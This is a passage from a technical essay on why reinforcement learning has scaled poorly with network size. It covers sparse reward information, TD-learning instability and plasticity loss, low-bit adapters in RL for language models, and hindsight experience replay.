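The signal also shrinks because, according to *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), the expected update for a question is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50 per cent and about 0.1 at 1 per cent. A larger batch reduces the noise but does not make the expected update larger.

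Noisy updates and a shortage of bits have different remedies. Training for ten times as many episodes provides up to ten times as many bits, but each update is just as noisy if the pass rate and batch size don't change. Dividing the same episodes into fewer, larger batches makes each update less noisy but adds no bits.

It is less clear that noise harms large networks more than small ones. The √p limit applies to each direction separately and does not depend on the number of parameters, but noise can add up across directions. Suppose the signal has a strength of 1 along one direction, and the noise has a strength of 0.1 along each of many independent directions. With 100 directions, the total noise is as strong as the signal. With 10,000, it is ten times as strong, and the algorithm has to take much smaller steps to improve reliably. In a real network, though, the noise in different weights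 is not independent, and many changes to the weights hardly affect behaviour, so the parameter count alone does not determine how much harm the noise does.

### What the argument predicts

If larger networks fail to help because feedback provides too few bits, they should help only once feedback becomes denser. The largest useful size should also grow with the total number of bits. This fits the RL scaling laws, where the best network size grows with compute, because more compute usually means more episodes. But the scaling laws are only weak evidence, because a longer run also gives a large network more time to train and more varied experience.

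A better test would keep the task fixed and change only the feedback, because different tasks differ in more than the number of bits. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, objects that sparse rewards cannot be the whole explanation, since agents learn some tasks with sparse rewards and fail at others. Zhao argues that it matters more whether the feedback lets a learner tell right answers from wrong ones and locate errors. A reward of zero for a failed program, for example, doesn't show whether the program has one typo or an unworkable design.

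Even on a single task, denser feedback would usually supply more bits and make the updates less noisy. Researchers could separate these effects by using larger batches while keeping the same sparse reward and number of episodes. If larger networks then began to help, noise would have been the obstacle.

The argument would be weaker if changing only the network's design or loss function made larger networks help, with the reward, number of episodes and batch size held fixed. Some reward-trained agents do improve with size after such changes, which suggests that the way RL trains its networks is at least part of the problem.

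## Does the way reinforcement learning networks are trained explain the lag instead?

In self-supervised learning, the target, such as the next word in a stored sentence, stays the same throughout training. Many RL agents instead use TD learning, in which the targets come partly from the network itself and change as it learns. According to the main rival explanation for the lag, this makes training so unstable that larger networks wouldn't help, no matter how many bits the reward carried.

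### Moving targets

A common form of TD learning trains a Q-network to reduce the squared error

(r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here "max" picks the action a′ with the highest estimate in the next state. Q̄ is the target network, an older copy of the Q-network that the algorithm updates more slowly.

Suppose the agent in the maze makes a move that earns no reward, and the best estimate for the next square is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the target for the move is about 0.50. After more successes, that estimate rises to 0.9, which raises the target to about 0.89. A network that had fitted the old target perfectly now has an error of about 0.4, although the maze has not changed.

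If a table stored a separate estimate for every square, the estimates would eventually settle. A network uses the same weights for many squares, so correcting one estimate shifts others, including those that the targets depend on. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its estimates are w for one square and 2w for the next. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero, but w starts at 1. The target for the first square is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, so the algorithm raises w. This also raises the estimate for the next square, which raises the target. With a step size of 0.5, each update multiplies w by 1.49, so after ten updates the estimate for the first square grows from 1 to about 54. Updates on the second square can bring w back down, but an agent that trains on stored experience may get too few of them. A target network slows this feedback but doesn't remove it.

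Choosing the highest estimate adds another bias. If four moves are all worth 0.5 and the network's estimates are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the errors average to zero, but the target uses 0.6.

### Errors that build up over long tasks

An error in one estimate also passes to the estimates for earlier states. Suppose each step back from the exit adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, and a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the accumulated error by 1% per step. Sixteen moves from the exit, the estimate is off by about 0.15. In a task of 1,000 moves, the estimate at the start is off by about 1, as much as the entire reward.

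*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this build-up stops RL from scaling. The researchers trained simulated robots on recorded experience in four very hard tasks, including moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The only reward signal was whether the robot reached its goal. Even with a billion recorded moves, 1,000 times the usual amount, none of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. The researchers then enlarged one method's network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or fell.

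To isolate the cause, the researchers built a toy combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary TD learning with a version whose targets add up the rewards from 64 moves before using the network's own estimate. Both versions must learn the same values, but the second passes them back in 64 times fewer steps. Ordinary TD learning deteriorated faster as the lock got longer. Passing values back in fewer steps also helped on the robot tasks, where agents with the original four-layer networks used additional data much better.

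The reward was equally sparse with and without the shorter chain, so a lack of information in the reward cannot explain the difference. This somewhat supports Hilton and colleagues' suspicion that RL favours smaller networks because of long time horizons. But the support is indirect, because Park and colleagues mostly varied the amount of data and their agents did not explore.

### Networks that stop adapting

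A long series of changing targets may also reduce a network's ability to fit new ones. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, using the outputs of a second, random network as targets. After a fixed amount of training, they replaced the second network with a new random one, and repeated this 30 times. The later targets were no harder than the first, but the smaller networks fitted them less and less well. The researchers call this capacity loss.

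The effect was milder in real agents. The researchers took snapshots of three kinds of Atari agent during training and gave each snapshot 50,000 steps to fit random targets. In most games, later snapshots fit the targets modestly worse than earlier ones.

Sparse rewards caused a more severe problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent needs a long series of correct moves to earn its first points, some networks came to represent nearly all situations alike, so they could hardly change the value of one without changing the others. The researchers saw no such consistent decline in Pong, where points are frequent. A penalty that kept some of the network's features close to their starting values considerably improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, even though the method of exploring was no better. Agents that learned to predict random signals as an additional task also did better there.

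That last result complicates the argument about bits. The random signals depended on what happened in the game but were unrelated to its score, so a denser training signal may help by keeping a network able to learn, even if the signal contains no information about which moves earn points.

Capacity loss is one form of a broader problem called plasticity loss. A network has lost plasticity if it learns a new task less well than a network with fresh random weights would. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, identified several independent causes:

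- Some units output zero for every input, so training can no longer change the weights leading into them.
- Other units respond to every input in a straight line, which limits what the network can compute.
- Weights can grow so large that an update of the usual size has little effect.
- Large targets do damage even if they never move. Networks that had learned random targets with a large constant added were worse at learning new targets afterwards.

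Large targets are a particular problem for successful agents. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a reward of 1 on every move has values near 100.

No single symptom identifies plasticity loss. According to *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), dead units, large weights and similar symptoms are correlated with more plasticity loss in some tasks and less in others.

Layer normalisation and weight decay together almost eliminated plasticity loss in Lyle and colleagues' artificial tasks. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, and weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The results in RL were less consistent. Layer normalisation improved performance modestly on Atari and a great deal on a simulated humanoid, but weight decay interfered with learning on Atari.

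The artificial tasks may also exaggerate the problem, because many of them replace all the targets at once. When the researchers changed only 1 per cent of the labels at a time, training hardly suffered. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also reports that plasticity loss matters less when tasks change gradually. TD targets often change gradually, though they can jump when an agent discovers a new source of reward.

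### Does instability hurt large networks more?

Instability can explain why larger networks fail to help only if it hurts them more than small ones. The evidence on capacity loss suggests the opposite. In the 2022 experiments, small networks lost the most capacity. Networks with about a million parameters, trained on the 1,000 images, even got better at fitting new targets as training went on.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found another problem that mainly affects small networks. They tested BRO and SimBa-v2, two agents designed for larger critics. Both use residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Both also use regularisation, which restrains the weights or signals to keep training stable. Fu and colleagues varied the critic's width (the number of units per layer) from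 256 to 4,096 and kept its depth fixed, because earlier work on these agents had found larger gains from width.

In a task where a humanoid robot had to learn to crawl, larger batches generally reduced the TD error on the agent's training data. But in networks 256 or 512 units wide, larger batches often failed to reduce the error on new data, or even increased it. Wider networks could use larger batches without this problem.

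Fu and colleagues blame the poor targets that small networks produce. To check this, they trained a second critic that learned the main critic's targets but didn't affect them. The second critic had a high error on new data when the main critic was narrow, even if the second critic itself was wide. But a narrower second critic could match the targets of a wide main critic quite well. So in a well-designed agent, a larger network can improve its own training by producing better targets.

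TD learning is also more predictable than its reputation suggests. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of updates an agent makes for each move it collects. With more updates per move, an agent needed fewer moves to reach a given score, and the number needed fell toward a fixed minimum following a power law. The researchers could predict the results of larger runs from small ones if they reduced the batch size and learning rate as updates became more frequent. They kept the network size constant, so these results concern stability, not parameter scaling.

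Moving targets alone do not prevent parameter scaling either. AlphaZero's search results change as its network improves, yet Neumann and Gros found large gains from additional parameters. But AlphaZero has a target for every move, and it trains its value estimates on who won, so errors in those estimates don't feed back into the targets the way they do in bootstrapping. Its success therefore fits both the sparse feedback explanation and the bootstrapping one. Plain policy gradient methods don't bootstrap, so bootstrapping can't explain why researchers would keep networks small in those methods.

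### Agents that improved with size

Older agents often did perform worse with larger networks. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) showed that changes to training could reverse this. It compared a new agent, BBF, with its predecessor, SR-SPR, on 26 Atari games, with only 100,000 moves per game, or about two hours of play. SR-SPR did best at one to two times the standard network width, and its performance collapsed at larger widths. BBF kept improving up to four times the standard width and did about equally well at eight.

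BBF and SR-SPR both reset their last layers to random weights every 40,000 updates, to stop the network from fitting early experience too closely. Both also move the earlier layers part of the way towards random weights, BBF by half and SR-SPR by a fifth. BBF adds weight decay, and after each reset its targets use the rewards from ten moves at first and three later. Its larger network also needed a target network, which several earlier agents had done without. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that larger networks may need more regularisation because they reduce their training loss faster. With these changes, BBF reached human-level scores overall and roughly matched DQN, an older agent that had 500 times as much experience.

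Both agents were also trained on a self-supervised task, predicting their own future internal representations. BBF did substantially worse without this task, but SR-SPR's performance collapsed despite it, so a denser signal was not enough to make a larger network useful.

The agent DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and then practises inside that model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained six versions, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, on the survival game Crafter and on a task in a three-dimensional environment. Larger versions scored higher and needed less experience. However, DreamerV3 depends mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, so these gains do not show that rewards alone can train a network of 400 million parameters.

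In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025), a larger version of DreamerV3 did better at making a simulated two-legged robot run but worse at making a four-legged one walk.

Also in 2023, DeepMind used a different method, imitation, to scale the main network of its Adaptive Agent to 265 million parameters. It first trained a smaller agent, then had the larger one imitate it while also learning from rewards. Without a smaller agent to imitate, the largest network learned almost nothing. Imitation provides a target for every move, as AlphaZero's search does, so this result supports the argument about sparse feedback at least as well as the argument about instability.

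### Changing only the design or the loss

In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) changed a single layer of the network and kept the reward and the amount of experience the same. They trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 20 Atari games. Making its second-to-last layer eight times as wide reduced scores by about 40 per cent. They also tried replacing that layer with a mixture of experts, several copies of the original layer that each process a different blend of the input. Going from one expert to eight raised scores by 20 per cent.

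The additional parameters may not have caused the gain. The agent performed about as well when the researchers shrank the eight experts until the network was roughly its original size. *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) later traced most of the gain to how the new layer receives the image. The standard design flattens the screen's features into one long list, while the mixture of experts receives them as separate tokens, one for each part of the screen. A single expert of suitable size kept the gain when it received tokens. This suggests that the widened layer failed because of its design, since the same rewards could successfully train a comparably large network.

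*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) changed the loss function. A standard critic outputs one number and learns by reducing the squared error. The paper's critic assigns a probability to each of a range of possible values and learns with the cross-entropy loss that language models use. If the possible values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the target is 0.86, the simplest method assigns a probability of 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.9, so that the weighted average is 0.86. HL-Gauss, which worked best, spreads the probability in a bell curve over about six neighbouring values.

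The algorithm computes these probabilities from the same target number, so they add no information about the task. Even so, training with them changed how network size affected performance. On 63 variants of the game Asteroids, agents trained with squared error got much worse as their networks grew from 18 layers to 101, with 44 million parameters, while agents trained with HL-Gauss improved slightly. On recordings of 40 Atari games, agents trained with squared error usually stopped improving beyond 34 layers, while those trained with HL-Gauss kept improving up to 101 layers and 80 million parameters. HL-Gauss also raised the peak performance of a 60-million-parameter network controlling a simulated robot arm by 67 per cent.

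HL-Gauss did not always improve scaling, however. In the mixture-of-experts agents, it raised scores by about 30 per cent regardless of the number of experts, so it did not increase the benefit of adding parameters.

Part of the benefit comes from handling noise better. When Farebrother and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. Their standard Atari setup repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, and when they switched this off, the two losses performed about equally well. Cross-entropy can also help when targets are large. Lyle and colleagues found that, in a simple RL task, it prevented the loss of plasticity that large targets had caused.

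### How scarce was the feedback?

These results show that too little feedback cannot have been the whole obstacle. But most of the experiments used tasks with plenty of feedback.

If an Atari agent earns a point on one move in 50, each move provides at most 0.14 bits of feedback. A standard run of 200 million frames has 50 million moves, because the agent chooses an action every four frames, so it provides up to 7 million bits. That is up to 3.5 bits per parameter for a network with 2 million parameters, about as much as a language model can store in each parameter. The Asteroids agents trained for 15 billion frames, which on the same assumption would provide up to about 12 bits for each of the largest network's 44 million parameters. The 32-layer agent, which received only one pass or fail per episode, got at most 0.2 bits per parameter. The Atari experiments therefore show that poor training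 can waste plentiful feedback, but they don't show that good training can make a large network useful when feedback is scarce.

BBF comes closer to testing that. Its 100,000 moves would carry only about 14,000 bits, for a network with well over a million weights, and it still benefited from greater width. But it learned from its self-supervised task as well as from the reward. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried mixtures of experts in two agents without such a task. They found no real difference after 100,000 moves, but they did find gains when training ran for 50 million. This fits the idea that larger networks need more feedback, although longer training helps in other ways too.

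Most of the successful changes also made networks wider rather than deeper. A wider layer can compute more features in parallel, but it does not let the network carry out more sequential steps. The 101-layer networks in Farebrother and colleagues' experiments are an exception, though their agents had to interpret images, a task for which deep networks already worked well in supervised learning. In most of these tasks, small networks could already earn some reward. No experiment used more stable training alone to make a larger network solve a task with very sparse rewards that small networks could not solve at all.

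## Why does reinforcement learning improve language models quickly if it conveys so little?

Some of the largest networks trained with RL get some of the sparsest feedback. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes an answer that can run to thousands of tokens, a program checks the final result, and the model receives only a pass or a fail. RLVR has more than doubled some models' scores on mathematics problems, sometimes within a few hundred updates, although learning from so few bits should be very slow.

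A language model may need very few bits from RL because it learned nearly everything else beforehand. Researchers can test this by limiting how much the model can store during RL. If it improves just as much when it can store very little, it did not need many bits.

### Training a small adapter instead of the whole model

LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small added set, is a convenient way to set that limit. It changes each weight matrix W to W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, is made from only 8,192 numbers.

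Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. The researchers used a plain policy gradient to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two sets of mathematics problems. With the best learning rate for each method, a rank-1 adapter matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning, as far as the noise in RL allowed them to tell. They then trained Qwen3, a model of similar size from Alibaba, on harder problems. Adapters of different ranks had almost the same learning curves as full fine-tuning, and the models learned to backtrack and check their own work with both methods.

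One of the Llama experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters. Tan and colleagues measured at least 2 bits per parameter for rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models. At that rate, the Llama adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the rewards could supply.

Thinking Machines Lab made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL without supervised fine-tuning first. Each of its 10,400 updates used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. These 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, so Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

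Supervised fine-tuning did depend on rank. On two datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, small adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Text supplies bits much faster than rewards do. At about 1 bit per token, which Thinking Machines Lab considers typical, 320 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain as many bits as the rewards from all 320,000 attempts.

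The rank-1 result leaves open how many bits RL actually needed, because the adapter had room for all of them.

### Training 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter much smaller than rank 1 allows. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its inputs most. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds these directions and writes the main part of W as UΣVᵀ. TinyLoRA then remixes them:

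W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, each of which scales one fixed, random change. All layers can share the same numbers, so 13 numbers can adjust a whole model. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. RL raised accuracy from 76 per cent to 91 with 13 trained parameters, and to 95 with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 with 120. Each RL run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 parameters could store at most 208 bits.

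The gain of 15 points probably overstates how much the model's reasoning improved. In another table in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained parameters scores 91.8, a gain of less than 4 points. The two baselines may differ because of the answer format. A model that solves a problem but gives the answer in the wrong format gets no credit, and RL can quickly correct this. The lower baseline could also be a mistake, since 76.0 is the table's figure for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

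The gains were larger on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3 per cent to 50.1. Training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2, so training 13 gave about two thirds of the gain from full training. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so differences in format may affect this comparison too.

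Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 per cent of their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems. The tests covered only mathematics, and other subjects may need larger updates.

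Morris and colleagues attribute the weaker results of supervised fine-tuning to the need to imitate every token of a solution, whether or not it matters for the answer, because a tiny adapter can't store that much detail. But the solutions came from outside the model, so their unfamiliar style may have hindered training as much as their length did.

### Fitting what RL taught into a kilobyte

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used RL to train a large adapter on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each run used 102,400 attempts. To compress each result, they then trained a second copy of the model, with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the first, giving the second copy feedback on every token it wrote. Finally, they rounded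 each of these numbers to one of five values.

The resulting updates ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 for database queries. Each of the four was under a kilobyte, yet they kept 84 to 97 per cent of the large adapters' performance. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for four pairs of models. In each pair, the original model matched the accuracy of the RL-trained model once it had a small adapter trained to imitate that model on just 100 problems.

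| Experiment | Most bits the rewards could supply | Trained parameters | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, rank-1 adapter | 320,000 | 3 million | room for about 6 million bits |
| Morris and colleagues, GSM8K | 90,000 | 13 | room for 208 bits |
| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics | 102,400 | 3,984 | 7,726 bits after compression |

A short update also comes with a guarantee that it works on new questions. Suppose a model's accuracy on m training questions is higher by ε than its accuracy on all questions of that kind. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one model does this by luck is at most e^(−2mε²). With C bits, one can describe at most 2^C different updates, so the chance that at least one of them does it is at most 2^C times as large. This limit falls below 1 only when ε is greater than

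√(C ln 2 / 2m)

For mathematics, C is 7,726 and m is 456,285, which gives a margin of about 7.7 percentage points. The margin rises to about 11 points after allowing for randomness in the model's answers and for testing on a sample of the questions. An update of 6 million bits would have a margin of more than 200 points, which guarantees nothing. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that this is why the researchers had to shrink the update to a few kilobytes at most.

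With 95 per cent confidence, the compressed models' accuracy on new questions is at least 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's, depending on the subject. RLVR therefore taught something more general than the answers to its training questions, although the guarantee covers only new questions from the same source.

The tiny adapter trained directly with rewards earned about 10 per cent less reward after the same number of steps than the copy that got feedback on every token. A small update can therefore be enough to capture what a model learns through RL and still be hard to find by RL alone. The result also suggests that a tiny adapter can learn well from dense feedback, as long as the feedback is on answers the model wrote itself.

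### Why a few bits can be enough

One explanation is that the bits in a reward, such as a pass or a fail, all concern what the model's developers care about. The many bits in a worked solution also specify the wording, the layout and the order of the steps, most of which could have been different without changing the answer. Learning to reproduce these details is mostly a distraction for a model that only needs to get the answer right.

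Pretraining also leaves little for reinforcement learning to change. Suppose a model can already answer questions in 1,000 ways, and one of them, such as working slowly and checking each step, nearly always leads to the right answer. Picking out that one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. Teaching a network with random weights to read the question and do the arithmetic would take far more.

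This explains why RL works quickly and where it stops working. With GRPO, the model stored none of the secret codes that Tan and colleagues planted, because it almost never guessed them. It did store some of the addition answers, where each success made the whole answer more likely. The limit of one bit per attempt therefore matters most for answers the model rarely produces.

The reward also introduces noise, because each update strengthens the irrelevant parts of a successful answer along with the useful ones. This noise is worst when few attempts succeed, so pretraining also helps by making successes common enough to learn from. For the same purpose, developers often add a stage before RL called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that shows the desired behaviour.

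### Learning only from successful answers

If irrelevant details were the main obstacle, fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers should work much worse than RL, because fine-tuning makes the model learn every token of those answers. Some people claim that fine-tuning does work much worse.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested this with RAFT. The model writes four answers to each of 1,024 problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains to predict the correct ones. The updated model then repeats the process with new problems. An improved version of the method, RAFT++, also corrects for the answers having come from a slightly older model, and limits how much each update can change the model.

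| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO, an actor-critic method | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

These are average scores on three mathematics tests. RAFT did worse than GRPO, but it nearly matched PPO on Qwen, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. The claim therefore holds only by a small margin in these experiments, although larger models or longer runs might widen the gap.

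RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds. GRPO then overtook it because training on successes alone soon made the model's answers less varied, so it had fewer new approaches to discover. When Xiong and colleagues allowed larger updates towards successful answers that the model had been unlikely to give, the Llama model's answers stayed more varied and RAFT++ did better.

Failures helped mainly by preserving this variety, and some did harm. In a plain policy gradient with a reward of −1 for each failure, the biggest improvement came from leaving out questions the model failed on every attempt. Training on those failures makes the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers but doesn't show it a better one.

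The small gap makes sense because the two approaches are closely related. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that RAFT amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. Both updates make each successful answer more likely and ignore the others. RAFT also doesn't give the model several bits of new information per token, because the model wrote the answer itself and learns only that the answer passed.

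Irrelevant detail can't explain much of RL's success, since RAFT reproduces the same detail and does almost as well. These results fit better with the idea that pretraining leaves little to change, because training a model on its own answers only makes it do more often what it already sometimes does.

### Are the gains narrow?

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggested that RL can succeed with so few bits because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari agents would get better at one game by learning another, but training on one usually made the next harder to learn. Its superhuman Go program could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects, and it gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that their developers had not expected. Ord predicted that as developers relied more on RL, models would keep improving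 at the tasks they trained on but would gain fewer unexpected abilities.

Checking this prediction requires knowing which gains came from RL. The clearest comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Citing OpenAI's data, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from RL.

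Some of o3's improvement came from reasoning at length before it answers. RL makes that extra reasoning useful, so the effects of RL training and longer reasoning are hard to separate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that RL training needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that data on RL scaling are limited.

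For newer models, the causes are even harder to separate. In a November 2026 note added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on an index of many benchmarks roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Large-scale RL on reasoning may have caused both changes, but pretraining has also improved sharply since then. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Gains from 2026 therefore cannot be assumed to come from RL alone.

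An index of benchmark scores would not show whether models have improved broadly. Developers train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure, such as mathematics and programming, so the average can rise quickly even if other skills barely improve.

Experiments that train on one kind of task and test on another are more informative, but their results are mixed. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four compressed models on the other three subjects, and in nine of the 12 cases the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's. Training on mathematics helped in all three other subjects, by as much as 25.9 points in general knowledge, but training on database queries left the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the original model's. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also found gains on standard mathematics tests not used in training,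 which came from the RL stage rather than the earlier imitation stage.

Training on games looks more like DeepMind's experience with Atari. In *Gym-V* (2026), RL on one game brought limited gains in others and sometimes made a model worse at them. On single-step visual tasks, training on a broad set of problems helped with other kinds of problem, while training on geometry alone sometimes hurt. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) recommends training in environments that give the agent detailed information and require more planning. It also found that step-by-step reasoning during RL helps a model keep its skills in other areas.

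OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in late 2026, coding agents that speed up AI research still perform unevenly. This fits Ord's prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a model can be uneven for many reasons besides RL.

So far, Ord's prediction seems right about narrow training but too pessimistic about training on reasoning. Training that conveys few bits can still improve a model broadly, because a small change to a habit the model uses everywhere, such as checking its work, can affect many subjects at once. An update of a few thousand bits also has little room for memorised answers, which is why Zhu and colleagues could guarantee that their update would work on new questions.

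### Starting from random weights

These experiments support part of the argument about bits and parameters. With rewards as the only feedback, training 8 billion parameters worked no better than training 3 million, as one would expect if the extra parameters had nothing to store.

In Morris and colleagues' experiments, however, larger frozen models benefited more from a tiny update, presumably because they had learned more in pretraining. RL can therefore make use of a very large network if another training method has already taught it a lot.

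An agent that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its own experience. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, while GPT-4's pretraining text supplied an estimated 30 trillion, nearly 6 million times as many. If a network needed even a thousandth of the pretraining bits to learn to use language, it would have to make at least 30 billion attempts at one bit each, and far more at the low pass rates of an untrained model.

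That comparison does not show that every agent trained from scratch gets too few bits from its reward, because many RL tasks are much simpler than language. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which six neurons were enough to play some Atari games adequately. If good behaviour is that simple, a small network may be all the task requires, and we can infer little about the reward from a larger network's failure to do better.

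The experiments with adapters measured how many parameters a pretrained model has to change, so they don't show that extra parameters are useless whenever a reward carries few bits. A network with random weights also has to learn useful features, and a larger network might learn them more easily even if a small one could store the final policy.

The most immediate difference between a pretrained language model and an untrained agent is the pass rate. The pretrained model already solves some problems, so RL has successes to reinforce, while an untrained agent in a large maze may never reach the exit.

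## How can an agent learn from episodes that earned no reward?

An agent that never finds the exit of a large maze has still found a way to the square where it stopped. If its task is to reach any square on request, every episode contains examples of success. Goal-conditioned RL uses this kind of task. The agent receives a goal as input, along with its current state, and succeeds if it reaches that goal.

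### Giving the agent a goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, noted that ordinary Q-learning can handle changing goals but does not exploit what they have in common, such as the walls of a maze, which are the same whichever square the agent is heading for. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG-learning, transferred knowledge between goals and beat Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment. As Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Kaelbling also showed that a move made in pursuit of one goal can serve as a training example for any other. The algorithm only has to calculate the reward the move would have earned under the other goal.

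In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network to estimate V(s, g), the value of state s when the goal is g. The network turned the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers, then combined them. It could estimate values for goals it had not trained on.

However, adding a goal to the input does not make the reward less sparse. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, note that such a network learns nothing until the agent reaches a goal it was aiming for, which becomes very unlikely when a goal has many dimensions. If an agent moving at random has a one in ten chance of matching the goal in each dimension, its chance of matching a six-dimensional goal is one in a million. In their experiments, this method failed to learn when goals had six dimensions.

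### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, solved this problem by changing the goal after the episode. Their method, which Abbeel had offered as a source of extra cherries for LeCun's cake, works as follows:

1. The agent receives a goal and acts until the episode ends.
2. The algorithm stores every move, together with the goal and the reward.
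3. It picks one or more states that the agent did reach, recalculates the rewards as if each had been the goal from the start, and stores the moves again with the new goals and rewards.
4. It trains the Q-function by TD learning on a random sample of the stored moves.

The third step, relabelling, works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It requires a method that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal, so it works with Q-learning but not with a plain policy gradient.

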